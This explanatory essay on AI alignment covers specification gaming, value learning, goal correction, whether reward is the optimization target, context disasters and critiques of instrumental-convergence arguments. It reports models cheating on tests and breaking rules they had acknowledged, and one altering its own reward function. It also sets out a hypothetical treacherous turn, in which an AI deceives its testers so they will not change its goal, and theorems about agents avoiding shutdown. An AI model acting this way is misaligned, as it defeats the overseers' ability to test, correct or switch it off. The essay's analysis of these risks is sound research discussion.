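Stuart Russell describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test millions of new compounds. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering.

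The model had inferred much of what the goal did not specify. Thorstad draws on Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that this kind of moral understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. Russell's story assumes that designers must write the goal as a bare formula, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect that a superintelligent system would need one.

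However, a conversation about an imaginary plan mainly tests whether a model understands an instruction. GPT-4o had no task to finish, so it could refuse without failing at one. Kouremetis et al. and Roth et al. tested models that did have tasks to finish. Some of these models acknowledged a rule in their reasoning, which shows they understood it, and then broke it.

Understanding what people want can still affect what a model does, since the models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested cheated less often when plainly told not to. These models seem to follow people's intentions more reliably when people state them, so intentions that people forget to state are a problem.

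One reader of *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. Tampering with the code that runs the tests can count as this. This is one person's impression, though it fits the mixed results above.

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) illustrates a similar difference with a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. As long as she knows more than the child, either version of the child will probably do the homework. But once the child who cares about her judgment learns to fool her, that child no longer needs to do the homework.

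If an agent pursues what people meant, including what they left unstated, its success predicts a good outcome. Evidence that it does so has to come from how it acts when a shortcut would meet the stated goal but go against what people meant, since an agent can explain people's wishes well without acting on them.

### Learning the goal and correcting it

Designers who can't write V down could have the agent learn it, an approach called *value learning*. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a version where the agent tries to maximize a hidden quantity rather than the reward itself. Each reward is an observation about that quantity, but the agent can also learn about it in other ways, just as someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

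An agent that is unsure about V can be careful about things its instructions don't mention. Suppose the hospital's agent is 90% sure the managers care only about waiting times, but thinks there is a 10% chance they also hate to see patients turned away. The fictional numbers below show how good each plan would be.

| Plan | If only waiting times matter | If turning patients away is terrible | Expected value |
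|---|---|---|---|
| Turn patients away | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Add evening clinics | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent adds evening clinics, even though it thinks turning patients away would probably be fine. It would do the same whenever it gave more than about a 3.6% probability to turning patients away being terrible. But if it gave that possibility zero probability, no evidence could ever raise it, and the agent would behave like the maximizer in the earlier sections. Value learning therefore extends the goal only to considerations the agent can recognise as possibly important.

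Learned goals also have their own faults, such as confusing means with ends, which Marklund and colleagues studied. *Unforeseen maximum* warns that a learned goal's size and complexity don't by themselves make it safe, because the outcome that best satisfies it may still be one nobody foresaw, especially after the agent becomes more capable.

People could also correct the goal while the agent is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems about how an agent with a fixed goal depletes whatever the goal leaves out, then extend their model to allow such corrections. In the extended model, a person reviews what the agent has done at regular intervals and either keeps the goal, replaces it or switches the agent off.

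This doesn't guarantee any benefit without further assumptions. Between two checks, the agent could destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a tiny gain in advertising revenue. The person can be certain of losing nothing only by switching the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this helps to raise a mentioned one. At each check, the person gives the agent a new goal made up of the attributes that would currently add the most V per unit of budget. V then keeps rising as long as the agent can't change the world much between checks.

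The improvement can stop before V reaches its maximum. In the paper's recommender example, the lowest of the four attributes is always the most sensitive. Suppose each goal can include only two attributes, and the system has reached (4, 4, 4, 7.21). Three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity, so the person can't pick a top two and the guarantee no longer holds. V is 19.2 at that point, and its maximum is 20.

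Their final result removes this obstacle with a stronger assumption, that the agent leaves every attribute outside its current goal exactly as it is. At each check, the person now picks the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent shifts some of the budget from the second to the first. If the agent has time to finish each trade, the recommender could reach the best state in three rounds:

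| Attributes in the goal | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.21 | 19.2 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.8 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every goal in the table leaves out half of what people value. Any of them would have led to a V of 14.1 if the original agent had pursued it indefinitely.

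The method works only if people can tell how much they would gain from a little more of each attribute, including well-being, which the designers left out of the original goal because it was hard to measure. Designers no longer need to write a complete goal, but someone has to keep monitoring everything a complete goal would have included. The agent also has to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not prevent them from changing its goal, as the agent in the broom example had a reason to do.

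### If the agent isn't trying to maximize its reward

Most of the mathematics in the earlier sections assumes that the agent maximizes U. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner challenges a common reason for expecting this of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but doesn't automatically become its goal.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it. The robot may later learn that if it pressed the button, it would keep pressing it and stop putting trash away. That gives it a reason not to start.

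One objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected organisms that left many descendants, but people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with it. If the only place where an agent can earn reward also has the only red object, training favours agents that like red objects as much as it favours agents that like reward.

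Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores very thoroughly. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner writes that, by the theorems' logic, a person would be certain to end up travelling across the world to take a highly rewarding drug.

Turner later added that his essay is about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest expected reward, would maximize reward. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disagreed and argued that reward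 is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Further training could also produce an agent that aims at reward. As long as doing the task always gets the most reward, such an agent has no advantage over one that does the task for its own sake. When something else gets more reward, the agent that aims at reward scores higher, and training strengthens the reasoning that helped it. This can only happen if the agent already reasons about reward at least occasionally. In 2022 Turner thought that an agent early in its training would not. He has since withdrawn that argument, because language models learn what reward is from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

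In his later essay, Turner therefore thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will aim at reward for its own sake. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task. As evidence, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only eight of 33,000 trials.

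Turner agrees that current models often game their specifications, for example by storing the correct answers to tests, but he argues that this isn't the same as pursuing reward for its own sake. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes training that rewards the wrong behaviour from a model cheating on a task it was given in a prompt. A model can cheat in everyday use, when it receives no reward.

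Even if Turner is right, meeting the goal is no better evidence of a good outcome. If the agent doesn't aim at U, people have less reason to expect it to achieve U in unfamiliar situations, and they still need to know what it does aim at. Something outside the agent can also select for U. In the compiler case, the search program would have kept the table of stored answers whatever Codex was aiming at. A person can also run a strong search by asking a modest agent for a thousand drafts and keeping the one with the highest score.

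### When a good record stops applying

Cautious engineers could test an AI in a restricted environment and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher John Danaher considered this a forceful objection to predictions of AI catastrophe. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why an AI that passes such tests might still cause harm later. In a context disaster, an AI is beneficial while it is weak or confined but becomes harmful once it is more capable or has more freedom.

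If an agent passes 1,000 tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 0.3% of tests like those. Arbital compares this to drawing samples from a barrel. The samples support statistical conclusions about that barrel, but conclusions about a different barrel depend on how similar the two are. Giving the agent new tools or a much stronger search is like switching barrels, so the 0.3% estimate may no longer hold.

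Arbital describes two main ways for a good record to mislead people. One is that the agent gains new options, and the highest-scoring option is no longer one that people like. The other is a *treacherous turn*, in which the agent already knows that its goal conflicts with what people want. It behaves well for now because they would otherwise change its goal. Arbital expresses the difference in terms of expected V, where "good" means better than never running the AI:

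| | What people expect during testing | What the agent expects during testing | What the agent expects after it gains new options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New options | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

Suppose an AI that maximizes smiles discovers that it could give people heroin. It remembers that its programmers changed its goal after an earlier incident, when it tickled people to make them smile. The AI understands that they would object to heroin too. It therefore behaves as reassuringly as it can, so that it will be able to produce more smiles later. More testing may not reveal this, because the AI gives the testers what they want to see. A better understanding of people makes the deception easier. (A third possibility on Arbital's list is that intense computation makes some part of the system behave in a new way.)

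A change of environment can lead to a bad outcome without any deception. In 2022, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but expects them to become rarer as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations. He points out that many known examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

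Wider training should help, since new situations are then less likely to be very different from the old ones. But it can't include options that nobody yet knows about, and a good explanation of the mistake doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it. A record is most reliable as evidence about more work of the same kind, with the same tools and a similar amount of search. It is much weaker when the work gets harder, as it did in the games that Roth and colleagues used.

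Arbital's argument is mainly about outward behaviour. Engineers who could inspect how an agent makes its decisions might learn something they couldn't learn from testing its behaviour, but the argument would still apply to anything the agent could disguise.

### Does an unwanted outcome have to be a catastrophe?

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that certain things, such as resources and control, help an agent achieve almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The hospital's agent could use more money and authority to shorten the queue, and a very different agent could use them to make paper clips. People who think AI could permanently disempower humanity often rely on this claim.

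Thorstad divides it into three claims of increasing strength:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He argues that none of these follows from the one before it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

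Thorstad also examines a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It defines an agent's power in a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[B(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s itself, and B(s) is the highest total reward the agent could get from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well in the future under many different goals.

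The theorem shows that a state offering at least as many options as another gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent that cares mainly about the long run can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only 24 of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 96.

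Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to seizing resources is only a conjecture. An agent could keep its options open to help people or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

His second criticism uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the switched-off state with 20 states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. They are 20 of the 24 states where it could settle, so by the same counting, most goals would lead it to Dreamland. Designers could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If this seems absurd because the agent would see that the 20 states are much alike, then counting states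 is also a poor way to predict what it will do about shutdown.

The third criticism seems the strongest. We can't infer how likely an agent is to have values that favour an action by counting the shuffles that favour it. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values over these options would favour a crime, but this doesn't mean that an honest person is honest by luck, because upbringing shapes people's values, as training shapes an agent's.

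The best reply to Thorstad is probably to give up the counting and argue from what goals leave out. If U gives no weight to people's control over their own lives, and that control gets in the way of maximizing U, a strong maximizer will sacrifice it for even a tiny gain, with no need for an unusual desire for power. Unlike such an agent, Thorstad gives weight to other people's welfare, which is why he refuses to rob the bank.

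Thorstad's third claim may also require too much, because it concerns a wide range of agents, and one very capable agent could be enough for a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad sets out to criticise, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. Thorstad could answer that even "some" needs evidence, and that an agent that has learned from human writing is unlikely to give people's freedom no weight. The disagreement then depends on whether agents act on what they understand about people, and on how hard they search.

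An unwanted outcome requires much less than a catastrophe does. The search only has to find an option that scores high on U and low on V. The CoastRunners boat did this by circling a lagoon, using only the game's controls.
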